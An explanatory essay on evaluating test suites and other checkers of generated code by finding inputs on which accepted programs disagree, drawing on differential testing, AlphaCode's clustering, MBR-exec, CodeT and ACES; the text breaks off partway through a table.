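# Testing a Checker by Finding Inputs on Which the Programs It Accepts Disagree

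## What it shows when a checker accepts programs that disagree

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging whether the outputs are right. This requires a source of right answers, called a test oracle, which a great deal of software lacks. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of research since 1978, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling desired from incorrect behaviour on a given input the "test oracle problem". It affects, for example, what Elaine Weyuker, an early writer on the subject, called non-testable programs. People write these programs "in order to determine the answer in the first place", so they have no known answers to check the outputs against.

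Language models have made this an everyday problem, because they can write dozens of programs from one task description, and a checker then has to accept or reject them. A checker is a test suite, a formal specification together with the verifier that proves programs against it, or a grading script. The programs it judges, each generated separately for the same task, are called candidate programs, and the ones it accepts form its accepted pool. With a reference solution, meaning a program trusted to be correct, one could compare the whole pool against it and count the checker's mistakes. Usually there isn't one, because anyone who already had a correct program would have little reason to generate more.

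Differential testing avoids part of this problem by comparing programs with each other. The standard reference, *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998), describes work on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. McKeeman's group fed the same machine-generated test program to several compilers and looked at the cases where the results differed, or where one compiler crashed or ran forever. Nobody had to work out the right result in advance. The computer ran millions of tests, most of them uninteresting, and a person looked only at the few on which the compilers disagreed. The method exposed new compiler bugs every day, though most were in rival compilers rather than Digital's own.

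The practice predates its name. Knight (1987), in the University of Virginia report to NASA *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, calls it comparison testing and lists earlier users, including developers of safety software for nuclear plants and of an automatic landing system. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Programs sampled from one prompt are attempts at the same specification, so they ought to agree on valid inputs.

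McKeeman was looking for bugs in compilers, but the same observation can also count against a checker. If a test suite has accepted two programs that behave differently on the same input, it is fair to ask whether it should have accepted both.

### One test and four programs

Take the task "return the second largest number in a list of at least two numbers", and suppose the checker is a test suite with a single test, `f([1,2,3]) = 2`. Four short Python programs pass:

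- `sorted(xs)[-2]` sorts the list and takes the second element from the end.
- `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` removes duplicates first and then does the same.
- `xs[-2]` takes the second element from the end of the list in whatever order it arrived.
- `heapq.nlargest(2, xs)[-1]` picks out the two largest elements and takes the smaller.

A valid input is one that the task statement allows, here any list of two or more numbers. A distinguishing input is a valid input on which two programs give different outputs. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) traces the term to the testing of finite-state machines, where a "distinguishing sequence" makes two states produce visibly different outputs. The table shows the four programs' outputs on the test's own list and on four others.

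| Input | `sorted(xs)[-2]` | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | `xs[-2]` | `heapq.nlargest(2, xs)[-1]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1,2,3]` (the test) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `[3,1,2]` | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `[3,3,1]` | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| `[3,3]` | 3 | error | 3 | 3 |
| `[5]` | error | error | error | 5 |

The program `xs[-2]` returns 1 on `[3,1,2]`. The second largest number is 2 on any sensible reading of the task, so this is a bug. The test missed it because its list happened to be in ascending order.

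For the list `[3,3,1]`, the second largest number is 3 if duplicates count and 1 if only distinct values do. Both conventions are in use, and the task statement doesn't specify which applies. A disagreement on this input therefore exposes an ambiguity in the task, and both programs may be correct. McKeeman had the same problem earlier with C, whose standard lets compilers treat some constructs differently, so two compilers can disagree and both be correct.

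Such gaps are common in real benchmarks. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) discusses task 294 of MBPP, a widely used set of beginner-level Python problems. The task, which closely resembles the running example, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, fractions and strings. In repeated trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any type, but the benchmark's tests required the largest integer.

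Test suites often don't test the choice a task leaves open. Mitsui built 40 tasks around one unstated choice each, wrote two reference programs per task that were meant to differ only in that choice, and had three models generate 600 test suites. In 42.7 percent of the suites (31.0 to 49.5 percent depending on the model), no test passed on one reference program and failed on the other. These figures come from a single-author preprint and from tasks selected to hide a choice, so they don't estimate the rate for programming tasks in general. The suite `f([1,2,3]) = 2` has the same gap, because its input contains no duplicates and so can't distinguish programs that differ only in how they handle them.

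On the input `[5]`, three programs crash and the heap version returns 5. This disagreement is meaningless because the task specifies at least two numbers, so a correct program may do anything when given only one. Excluding such inputs takes work. For every difference that McKeeman's system found, it regenerated the test program with each arithmetic operation wrapped in a check for violations of the C standard, and discarded the test if a check fired.

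The list `[3,3]` is harder to classify. The statement allows it because it has two numbers, but the version with `set` crashes because only one distinct value remains. Under the distinct-values reading, then, a permitted input has no answer, which is some reason to think that whoever wrote "at least two numbers" meant duplicates to count. A filter that treats crashes as evidence of bad input would remove this evidence. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) describes such a filter, which discards any input on which the code under test crashes because it is hard to tell whether the code or the input is flawed. The paper acknowledges that this also removes some valid inputs. If the code under test were `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, the filter would discard `[3,3]`.

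*CONTRA* (2026), a system that looks for questions worth asking the user, uses a stricter test. For each of two readings of a task, it generates three programs, then runs all six on at least seven inputs that are valid under both readings. An output counts as stable for a reading only if at least two of that reading's three programs agree on it. Using only inputs valid under both readings rules out cases like `[3,3]`, and requiring two programs to agree keeps one buggy program from being mistaken for a second reading.

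Other systems classify disagreements less precisely. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) samples several programs, runs them on generated inputs and calls the requirement ambiguous if any outputs differ. On the running example, that rule would return "ambiguous" from `[3,1,2]` alone, even though the disagreement on that input comes only from a missing sort. *CornerCase* (2026), which tests implementations of network protocols, uses a language model to separate genuine bugs from misconfiguration and from cases where several behaviours are acceptable. The model comments on each disagreement and scores from 0 to 10 how likely it is to be a real bug. The scores help a person decide which disagreements to read first, but even a score of 9 doesn't prove that the bug is real.

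### The inference and its premises

The useful inference needs four premises: the task is single-answer, meaning that every valid input has exactly one correct output; the input $x$ is valid; the programs $p$ and $q$ are deterministic; and the checker has accepted both programs although $p(x) \neq q(x)$.

Let $f^*(x)$ be the one correct output on $x$. It can't equal both $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, so at least one of the programs is wrong on $x$. Since the checker accepted both, it has made at least one false acceptance. We can conclude this without knowing $f^*(x)$. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) base their method on the same step in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They assume that each task description has a set of inputs and one correct function defined on it. They also claim that a detector built this way never raises a false alarm, which is true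 under that assumption. The assumption may not hold for someone who runs the four programs on `[3,3,1]` without settling how the task treats duplicates.

Determinism is the least demanding of the premises, because a program whose answer to a single-answer task changes from run to run is wrong in at least some runs anyway. The problem is variation caused by the machine, such as a timeout under heavy load, which a harness may record as a different output.

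Using $\neq$ also requires deciding which outputs count as different. On the list `[2, 2.0]`, `sorted(xs)[-2]` returns `2` and the heap version returns `2.0`. Python treats the two as equal, but a harness that compares printed text reports a disagreement between two programs that compute the same thing. McKeeman's group printed floating-point results to only a few digits for this reason. Mitsui treats all exceptions as one outcome because the choice under study is whether to raise an error, not which one.

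Disagreement between two programs does not show which one is wrong, and sometimes both are. If duplicates count, the right answer on `[3,3,1,2]` is 3, but the version with `set` returns 2 and `xs[-2]` returns 1. A natural next step is to take a vote, and He and colleagues call deviating versions "more likely to be incorrect". That is a reasonable assumption, but the majority can be wrong. If only distinct values count, the right answer on `[3,3,1]` is 1, but three of the four programs return 3.

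Agreement doesn't establish correctness either. `sorted(xs)[-2]` and the heap version agree on every valid list of ordinary numbers, so no search will find one on which they disagree. If the task meant the second-largest distinct value, both programs make the same mistake, and comparing them can't reveal it.

How often this happens depends a good deal on where the programs come from. Knight's report draws on an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the experimenters ran each program on a million random tests. Programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were statistically independent, but faults with identical failure behaviour were very rare. Two faults typically caused the same failure on some inputs and separate failures on others, so a long enough search could find inputs on which the programs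 disagreed.

Programs sampled from a single model seem less likely to reveal mistakes by disagreeing. Richter and Papadakis drew programs repeatedly from each of three models released in 2025 and grouped those that gave the same outputs on the benchmark's test inputs. On over 10 percent of MBPP tasks, 3 percent of HumanEval tasks and 32 percent of LiveCodeBench tasks, all of a model's programs behaved the same way and were wrong. When they made the MBPP task descriptions deliberately vague, the share rose to over 50 percent. A model asked repeatedly tends to misread a specification in the same place, whereas twenty-seven students misread one in different places. I'd guess that pools drawn from several models would do better, but the nearest available figures concern ambiguity rather than mistakes. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), which introduced Orchid, a benchmark of ambiguous requirements,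 found that ambiguity increases variation both between models and between samples from one model. Mitsui cites its finding that two programs from the same model differ on 28 percent of inputs, and two from different models on 57 percent.

### Two measures of the checker

A single false acceptance is a weak criticism of a checker, since nearly every test suite wrongly accepts some programs. Comparing checkers requires a quantity, and disagreement among the accepted programs provides two.

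The simpler one is the share of accepted pairs for which a search finds a distinguishing input. Four accepted programs make six pairs. `[3,1,2]` separates `xs[-2]` from the other three programs, and `[3,3,1]` separates the version with `set` from the other three. Together, the two inputs separate every pair except the sorting and heap versions, which is five of the six. Adding the test `f([3,1,2]) = 2` removes `xs[-2]` from the pool and leaves three pairs, two of them separated. Adding `f([3,3,1]) = 3` as well settles the ambiguity and removes the version with `set`. The one remaining pair has no distinguishing input.

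The other measure is the accepted-pair disagreement rate: the probability that two programs drawn from the accepted pool differ on an input drawn from a stated distribution,

$$\mathbb{P}\left(p(X) \neq q(X)\right).$$

It follows a definition by Valentin and colleagues, who draw the two programs from everything a model generates and prove that their version puts a floor under the model's error rate. Restricting the draw to accepted programs makes it a statement about the checker. For the single-test suite, let the inputs be lists of three numbers, each drawn at random from 1, 2 and 3, and count an error as an output. There are 27 such lists and six pairs of programs, so 162 comparisons, of which 60 come out different. The rate is 10/27, or about 37 percent. (This is for two distinct programs. If the same program can come up twice in a draw, as in the definition by Valentin and colleagues,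 the rate falls to 5/18, about 28 percent.)

The disagreement rate and the share of separated pairs can lead to different conclusions. If the three numbers are drawn from 1 to 1,000 instead, a repeated maximum becomes rare, and the sorting version and the version with `set` disagree on only 0.15 percent of lists, down from 12 lists in 27. The rate for the whole pool falls only from 37 to about 33 percent, because `xs[-2]` accounts for nearly all of it. A pool with one crude bug can therefore have a high rate while a real ambiguity adds almost nothing to it. The share of separated pairs gives both problems the same weight, provided the search finds them. A search that tries 100 random lists from the wider range misses every repeated maximum about 86 percent of the time, and it then separates three of the six pairs instead of five.

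The share therefore always depends on the search as well as the checker. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) points out that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether some input makes them differ. *CONTRA* likewise cautions that its own check's failure to find a difference does not establish that the programs behave alike.

Both measures also depend on the candidates. If all four programs had been copies of `xs[-2]`, both measures would have been zero, even though the test would have been just as weak. Neither measure detects when a checker rejects correct programs. A suite with the mistaken entry `f([3,1,2]) = 1` accepts `xs[-2]` and rejects the other three, which leaves no pair to compare. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Disagreement among accepted programs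 is relevant only to soundness, while a checker's discrimination, its ability to accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones, includes both soundness and completeness.

The usual measures of a test suite don't require rival programs. Code coverage is the proportion of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. The single test above executes every statement of all four programs, including the broken one, so its coverage is 100 percent. The mutation score comes from making small deliberate changes to a program and counting how many of the altered versions, called mutants, fail the tests. Changing the index in `sorted(xs)[-2]` to -1 or -3 produces two mutants that both fail the test, so the score is again 100 percent. But deleting the call to `sorted` produces the mutant `xs[-2]`, which passes. In that case mutation gives the same evidence as comparison. A mutation tool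 is less likely to insert a call to `set`, but a second programmer or a second sample might well include one.

Researchers have long argued about how well these scores track the ability to find bugs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls coverage a weak proxy and mutation analysis a stronger criterion. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) generated about 101,000 tests with 11 models for 318 Java methods with known bugs. They found that both scores can help in comparing models when the code given to the model is presumably correct and the aim is to catch later breakage. When that code may already contain the bug, coverage is no longer a reliable indicator, and mutation analysis doesn't apply because it requires a suite that passes on the existing code, where a test that exposes the bug fails. Comparing accepted programs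 requires at least two that behave differently and an input that shows the difference, but it doesn't require a starting program that is presumed correct.

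## AlphaCode groups the programs that pass the example tests

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for entering programming contests, made grouping by behaviour a standard step in code generation. A contest problem describes a task in words and gives one or two example tests, each an input with its expected output. The contest's server judges submissions on hidden tests. As Li, Choi and colleagues explain in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), AlphaCode could check its programs only against the example tests and could submit only ten per problem. The example tests were therefore its checker, and far more programs passed them than it could submit.

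### From a million samples to ten submissions

AlphaCode first uses a language model to write up to a million candidate programs for a problem, half in Python and half in C++. To vary the programs, each prompt includes a random difficulty rating and random topic tags.

AlphaCode then discards every program that fails an example test. With the largest model, which has 41 billion parameters, an average of 0.73 percent of samples pass, or about 7,300 out of a million. Some problems are left with tens of thousands of programs, and about 8 percent of problems are left with none.

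To avoid wasting its ten submissions on programs that are written differently but do the same thing, AlphaCode runs up to 8,192 of the programs that pass the example tests on 50 new inputs and groups those with identical outputs into clusters. It submits one program from each cluster, from the largest to the smallest, and returns to the largest if there are fewer than ten clusters. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best. They suggest this is because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways.

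The table gives the percentage of problems that the largest model solved with ten submissions. Both versions filter on the example tests first.

| Samples per problem | Validation set, no clustering | Validation set, clustering | Test set, no clustering | Test set, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9 | 21.0 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| 10,000 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 23.2 | 25.4 |
| 100,000 | 28.2 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 29.6 |
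| 1,000,000 | 31.8 | 34.2 | not reported | not reported |

Clustering helps in every row, but not by much. The validation set has 117 problems, so the gain at a million samples is about three problems, and the figures come from a single trained model. The 4.1-point gain at 1,000 samples is probably partly noise. At that size, only about seven programs per problem pass the filter, which is fewer than AlphaCode may submit even without clustering.

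A smaller model with 1 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned five times, gives better evidence. Clustering barely changed its solve rate at 1,000 samples (12.4 percent without, 12.2 with) but raised it from 24.2 to 28.4 percent at a million. This is what we would expect if clustering matters only when many programs pass the example tests. Even at a million samples, the model with clustering solved far fewer problems than it would have with a perfect choice among the samples.

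AlphaCode 2 has since surpassed these solve rates. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system that still filters and clusters programs, but uses a scoring model to pick the best candidate from each of the ten largest clusters. According to The Decoder's *AlphaCode 2 is the hidden champion of Google's Gemini project*, AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85 percent of human competitors, compared with almost 46 percent for the original. Google DeepMind credits the improvement to a stronger underlying model, Gemini Pro, so it is little evidence of how much clustering helps.

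### A model that writes inputs without outputs

The 50 new inputs come from a separate model trained to predict a problem's test inputs from its description. The model doesn't supply expected outputs, which would require solving the problem. Clustering doesn't need them, so AlphaCode can use it during a contest.

These inputs may be invalid, especially when a problem has complicated constraints, but Li and colleagues found that even invalid inputs can be useful for grouping. In the second-largest-number task, for example, the list `["b","c","a"]` is invalid because it contains no numbers. The two sorting programs and the heap version all return `"b"` on it, while `xs[-2]` returns `"c"`. This difference exposes the same missing sort as the valid list `[3,1,2]`.

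The invalid list `[5]` is less helpful because it separates the heap version from `sorted(xs)[-2]`, although the two agree on every valid list of ordinary numbers. If both are correct, their cluster has split unnecessarily. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. The harm to AlphaCode is limited. It may use two submissions on equivalent programs, or try a correct cluster later than it should because the split made it smaller.

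The same split is a serious error when judging the checker, because it would falsely count as proof that the checker accepted a wrong program. You can't tell from the outputs alone that `["b","c","a"]` exposed a real bug and `[5]` did not, so someone has to check whether the input is valid or find a valid one that shows the same difference.

Li and colleagues took more care over validity when they wrote extra tests for CodeContests, the dataset of contest problems they released with AlphaCode. They made new inputs by altering existing ones, such as by changing an integer slightly or swapping characters in a string. They then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. Later systems use mutation to search for disagreements directly.

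Because this filter runs programs known to be correct, a disagreement means that the input is invalid or has several right answers, rather than that a program is wrong. The filter can miss an invalid input if all 30 correct programs agree on it. AlphaCode could not use the filter during a contest, when no correct solutions were available.

### How often the tests accepted wrong programs

The extra tests were needed because the existing ones let many wrong programs through. Codeforces, the contest site that supplied many of the problems, truncates test cases longer than about 400 characters, so the suites collected from it were incomplete. To measure how often wrong programs passed, Li and colleagues chose 50 problems per dataset that their 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and examined one accepted program for each by hand. The false-positive rate is the share of these programs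 that were wrong.

| Dataset | Average tests per problem | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 20.99 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 30% |
| CodeContests, before changes | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests, after changes | 203.7 | 4% |

APPS and HumanEval are earlier collections of programming problems. APPS had more tests per problem than the original CodeContests but nearly the same false-positive rate, so the number of tests is a poor guide to how well they catch wrong programs. Li and colleagues point out that an average can hide problems with very few tests, and that several tests may cover similar cases.

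The fall from 62 to 4 percent is too large for the small sample to explain, but the final figure is imprecise. It represents two wrong programs out of 50, and if the true rate were 10 percent, a sample of that size would still contain two or fewer wrong programs about one time in nine. The fall is also not due only to the extra tests, because the team removed validation and test problems that still had too few tests.

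The rates also depend on the number of samples drawn per problem, because more samples give a wrong program more chances to pass the tests. The model drew a million per problem for CodeContests but only 200 for HumanEval. The 4 percent excludes correct programs that were too slow for the contest's limits. With those included, the final CodeContests tests wrongly accepted 46 percent of the programs examined. Comparing outputs would not find the slow correct programs, because they give the same answers as fast ones if they have time to finish.

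### What the clusters reveal about the example tests

Li and colleagues used the clusters to choose submissions and did not report them as a score for the example tests. The clusters can still be used to score those tests, because every clustered program has already passed them. If the task is single-answer and all the new inputs are valid, the correct programs must give identical outputs and so belong to one cluster. If the programs form $k$ clusters in that case, at least $k-1$ of them contain only wrong programs.

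The sizes of the clusters say more. Suppose there are $n$ survivors and the clusters have sizes $n_1 \geq n_2 \geq \dots \geq n_k$. At most $n_1$ programs can be correct, so the tests have accepted at least $n-n_1$ wrong ones. The share of accepted pairs that the inputs separate is

$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{n_i(n_i-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The inputs `[3,1,2]` and `[3,3,1]` split the four programs in the running example into clusters of sizes 2, 1 and 1. The formula gives 5/6, the same result as counting the pairs. Once the task settles how to treat duplicates, at least two of the four programs must be wrong. More than two are wrong if the largest cluster is wrong, as it is here if only distinct values count.

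Applying this to AlphaCode's own clusters would require excluding invalid inputs and problems with several correct outputs. On such problems, programs from ten different clusters could all be correct. Li and colleagues put about a quarter of the validation problems in this category. They counted a problem if, on some test, correct human solutions gave at least five different outputs or two different outputs each came from more than one of those solutions.

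The published solve rates suggest that the example tests were weak. With a million samples, the largest model produced at least one program that passed them on 92 percent of validation problems, but it solved only 34 percent with clustering and ten submissions. On roughly 58 percent of problems, the submitted programs passed the example tests but failed the full set. Some may only have been too slow, or have given an acceptable answer that differed from the one the dataset's judge expected. Still, a checker with one or two examples, written mainly to explain the task to contestants, was unlikely to reject every wrong program.

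Clustering would be more informative if applied to programs that had passed the hidden tests. Li and colleagues manually inspected 50 accepted programs in the original CodeContests and found that 31 were wrong. Comparing each program's outputs with those of other accepted programs might have exposed some of these mistakes automatically, provided the other programs didn't share them.

### Observational equivalence and MBR-exec

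Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, grouped programs by their outputs long before AlphaCode. In programming by example, the specification is just a few inputs with their outputs. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) gives the examples 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 4 → 16, and notes that so few examples don't determine the intended program. Squaring fits them, but so does $x^2+(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)$, which returns 31 on the input 5 instead of 25.

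A synthesis tool that searches through all small programs finds many that behave the same way. *TRANSIT* (Udupa, Raghavan and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool for programming distributed protocols that keeps only one expression for each list of outputs on the examples. Suppose the first example sets $a=5$, $b=3$ and $c=4$, and the second sets $a=3$, $b=1$ and $c=2$. The expressions $a+b$, $b+a$ and $c+c$ all return 8 and then 4, so the tool keeps one of them. For expressions with more than ten symbols, this often cut the number of expressions the search had to explore by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

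Albarghouthi, Gulwani and Kincaid, in *Recursive Program Synthesis*, used the same shortcut in their tool Escher and named the property observational equivalence. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) credits these two tools with introducing the wider search technique and shows the shortcut reducing one early stage of a search from 80 programs to 15.

Expressions labeled "equivalent" may still differ on inputs outside the examples. The expressions $a+b$ and $b+a$ always agree, but $c+c$ agrees with them only on these examples. When the specification contains more than concrete examples, Udupa and colleagues use a solver to check each promising expression against the full specification. If the expression fails, the tool turns the failure into a new example and searches again. Expressions that gave the same outputs in one round can then give different outputs in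 the next.

Li, Key and Ellis (2022), in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, connect this older idea to AlphaCode's clustering. The synthesis tools, however, compare programs on the examples in the specification, and all programs that satisfy those examples give the same outputs on them. Observational equivalence on the checker's own inputs can therefore never separate two accepted programs. AlphaCode could separate them because it added inputs the checker had not used.

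A closely related method appeared in the same year as AlphaCode. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, introduced MBR-exec, short for execution-based minimum Bayes risk decoding. It runs a set $\mathcal{P}$ of sampled programs on some inputs $\mathcal{T}$ and chooses the program that disagrees with the fewest others:

$$\hat p=\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\sum_{q\in\mathcal P}\max_{t\in\mathcal T}\mathbf 1[p(t)\neq q(t)].$$

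The maximum is 1 if two programs differ on any input and 0 if they agree on all inputs. For programs that run without errors, the sum is therefore the number of samples outside the program's cluster, so minimising it means choosing from the largest cluster. MBR-exec breaks ties using the language model's probabilities. It selects only one program, whereas AlphaCode can try ten clusters.

On Spider, a benchmark of questions to translate into database queries, Shi and colleagues used 25 samples from OpenAI's Codex model and got the right result 63.6 percent of the time, compared with an average of 48.5 percent for a single random sample. The method did not use the correct outputs, but it took its inputs from the benchmark, so it largely avoided AlphaCode's problem with invalid inputs. Shi and colleagues note that valid inputs are often easier to obtain than correct outputs.

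Anyone using MBR-exec to judge a checker would first need to change how it treats errors. It counts a program that fails to run as different from every other program, including others that fail on the same input. This steers the choice away from programs that crash. But if a task requires an error on some input, two correct programs that both raise it would count as disagreeing.

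## CodeT and ACES judge tests by which programs pass them

AlphaCode and MBR-exec run programs on inputs without knowing the correct outputs. CodeT, a method from Microsoft, also has the language model write the expected outputs, so each input becomes a test that a program can pass or fail. The model gets some of these outputs wrong, and some of the programs too, so *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) judges the programs and the tests together.

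### How CodeT scores programs and tests

For each problem in HumanEval, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 programs and 100 batches of tests, and kept up to five tests from each batch. They prompted the model for tests with the function's description, an empty body, a comment about checking the function's correctness, and the word `assert`, which the model completed with an input and an expected output. They first removed the worked examples from the description so that the model couldn't copy them.

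CodeT runs every program on every test and records the results in a pass matrix, a table with a row for each program, a column for each test, and a 1 wherever the program passes. Programs with identical rows form a consensus set, together with the tests they all pass. If $S_x$ is the set's programs and $S_y$ its tests, the score is

$$f(S)=|S_x|\,|S_y|.$$

CodeT returns any program from the highest-scoring set. The reasoning, which Chen and colleagues call dual execution agreement, is that a correct program should pass many tests and have other programs that behave like it. This assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples and that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance.

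In the earlier second-largest-number task, suppose that duplicates count. A model has written five tests, and the last is wrong because the second largest number in `[5,4]` is 4.

| Program | `f([1,2,3]) = 2` | `f([3,1,2]) = 2` | `f([-1,-5,-3]) = -3` | `f([3,1,3]) = 3` | `f([5,4]) = 5` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
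| `xs[-2]` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `heapq.nlargest(2, xs)[-1]` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sorting and heap versions have the same row, so they form a consensus set with a score of 2 × 4 = 8. The version with `set` scores 1 × 3 = 3, and `xs[-2]` scores 1 × 2 = 2. CodeT therefore returns one of the two correct programs.

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used the square root of $|S_x|$, because they considered the number of tests passed better evidence than the number of programs in the set. This can change which set scores highest. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that removes the vowels from a text. The correct consensus set had 31 programs and 170 tests, while a set whose programs did not handle capital letters had 41 programs and 147 tests. The formula above gives the wrong set the higher score, 6,027 to 5,270. With the square root, the correct set scores higher, about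 947 to 941.

With code-davinci-002, the strongest of OpenAI's Codex models in the study, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with one submission from 47.0 to 65.8 percent. The CodeT team's version of AlphaCode's clustering reached 55.1 percent. One reason for the gap is that programs that return the same constant for every input, such as `None` or 0, form a large output cluster but pass few tests. Both parts of CodeT's score contributed to its result. Ranking the sets only by their number of programs gave 55.9 percent, and ranking them only by their number of tests gave 58.4 percent.

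These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a fairly small open model from 2024, scored 87.7 percent on single attempts without any selection, though with different prompts.

### What the pass matrix leaves out

Programs that pass the same tests can still behave differently on other inputs, although Chen and colleagues write that they "have the same functionality". Without the test on `[3,1,3]`, the version with `set` would have the same row as the sorting and heap versions. The three would form a consensus set with a score of 3 × 3 = 9, and CodeT might return any of them, although they disagree on every list with a repeated maximum. The score doesn't show whether a consensus set contains such disagreements.

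The matrix also discards information about inputs that the tests do contain. On `[3,1,2]`, `xs[-2]` returns 1 and `max(xs)` returns 3, but both fail the test, so both get a 0. AlphaCode's clustering would separate them because their outputs differ. Programs that give the same outputs on all the test inputs must pass the same tests, so on those inputs consensus sets can merge output clusters but never split one.

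Like observational equivalence, the pass matrix can't distinguish between the programs a checker accepts. Their rows are all 1s, so CodeT would put them in one consensus set.

A less strict comparison doesn't solve this. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) treat CodeT, AlphaCode and MBR-exec as different ways of estimating the probability that a program is correct. Instead of requiring identical rows, they suggest measuring similarity as the share of tests on which two programs have the same result. In the table, the sorting version and the version with `set` agree on four of the five tests, so their similarity is 0.8, while CodeT treats them as different. Menet and colleagues prove that similarity gives a less noisy estimate than requiring identical rows, and it selected better programs in their experiments with seven open models.

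That makes sense for choosing a program, but it can be misleading for judging a checker. On a single-answer task, if two accepted programs give different outputs on one valid input, the checker has accepted at least one wrong program, even if the two agree on a thousand other inputs and have a similarity of 0.999.

### When programs and tests share a misreading

On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001, a weaker Codex model, wrote a correct program but CodeT didn't rank that program's consensus set first. Chen and colleagues attribute 20 percent of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, uncovered corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem.

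In one failure, the function should return true if a string's length is a prime number. Twenty programs wrongly returned true for a string of length 1 and passed 205 tests. Nine correct programs passed 222 tests, but their set ranked third. The tests had separated the correct programs from the wrong ones, but the scoring rule ranked the larger group higher.

In another case, the tests favoured the wrong programs. The problem asks for the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The winning set had 16 programs and 102 tests, and the correct set had 7 programs and 96 tests. Chen and colleagues print one program from the winning set. It restarts its running total whenever the total falls below zero, which is the rule for finding the largest sum. On `[-1,-2]` it returns -2 instead of -3. Chen and colleagues call this the most common kind of failure, in which the model misunderstands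 the problem and writes both programs and tests that reflect the misunderstanding. Measuring code coverage would not have helped much to detect this, because the tests from all three Codex models executed about 95 percent of the statements in HumanEval's reference solutions.

There is some evidence that a model's tests don't merely repeat the mistakes in its programs. If a model's programs and tests reflected the same beliefs about a task, the share of its programs that behave like a given program would equal the probability that a test suite from the same model accepts that program. Menet and colleagues found that these two values don't match in current models. So tests can sometimes correct a mistake common among the programs, although the mismatch doesn't show whether the tests or the programs are more reliable.

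In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) use CodeT's agreement to judge the tests. Their system, ConVerTest, selects a program with the square-root score, treats it as the reference solution, and keeps only the tests it passes. They tried this with three models, including GPT-5-Mini, on two sets of Python problems. They counted a test as valid if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it. Filtering raised the share of valid tests from between 51 and 77 percent to between 84 and 91 percent.

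The filter depends on the selected program being right wherever the tests are wrong. Taherkhani and colleagues examined 100 invalid tests and found that 28 required behaviour that wasn't in the description, 15 were based on a misunderstanding of the function's logic, and 12 on a misreading of an edge case. A program could easily contain any of these mistakes. If the selected program contains the same mistake as a test, ConVerTest keeps that test and discards a correct one that contradicts it.

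### ACES weighs each test by how well it separates programs

CodeT gives every test the same weight, whether it is useful, redundant or wrong. Sun and colleagues respond by weighting tests according to how well they separate correct programs from incorrect ones. For a test $j$, let $\alpha_j$ be the probability that a correct program passes it and $\beta_j$ the probability that an incorrect program does. The test's discriminative power is

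$$\delta_j=\alpha_j-\beta_j.$$

A test is informative if $\delta_j$ is positive, misleading if it is negative, and uninformative if it is zero.

According to Sun and colleagues, a test with a wrong expected output can still be informative if some correct programs pass it and incorrect programs pass it less often. This can't happen when the input is valid and the task has a single answer, because all correct programs then give the same output. Either all of them pass the test or none does, so $\alpha_j$ must be 1 or 0. A value in between means the input is invalid, the task allows several answers, or some programs labelled correct are wrong. In the experiments, "correct" means that a program passes the benchmark's own tests, so a generated test that only some of those programs pass would be a reason to doubt the benchmark's tests or its task description.

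Computing $\delta_j$ directly requires knowing which programs are correct. ACES, short for AUC Consistency Scoring, estimates it by comparing each test with all the others. It sets one test aside and scores each program by how many of the remaining tests it passes. Among all pairs of one program that passes the set-aside test and one that fails it, ACES then computes the share in which the passing program has the higher score, counting a tie as half. Sun and colleagues call this share the leave-one-out AUC, after the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking quality. A value above 1/2 means that programs that pass the test tend to pass more of the other tests than programs that fail it.

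The table shows this for the five tests above, again assuming that duplicates count.

| Test | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Leave-one-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `f([1,2,3]) = 2` | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
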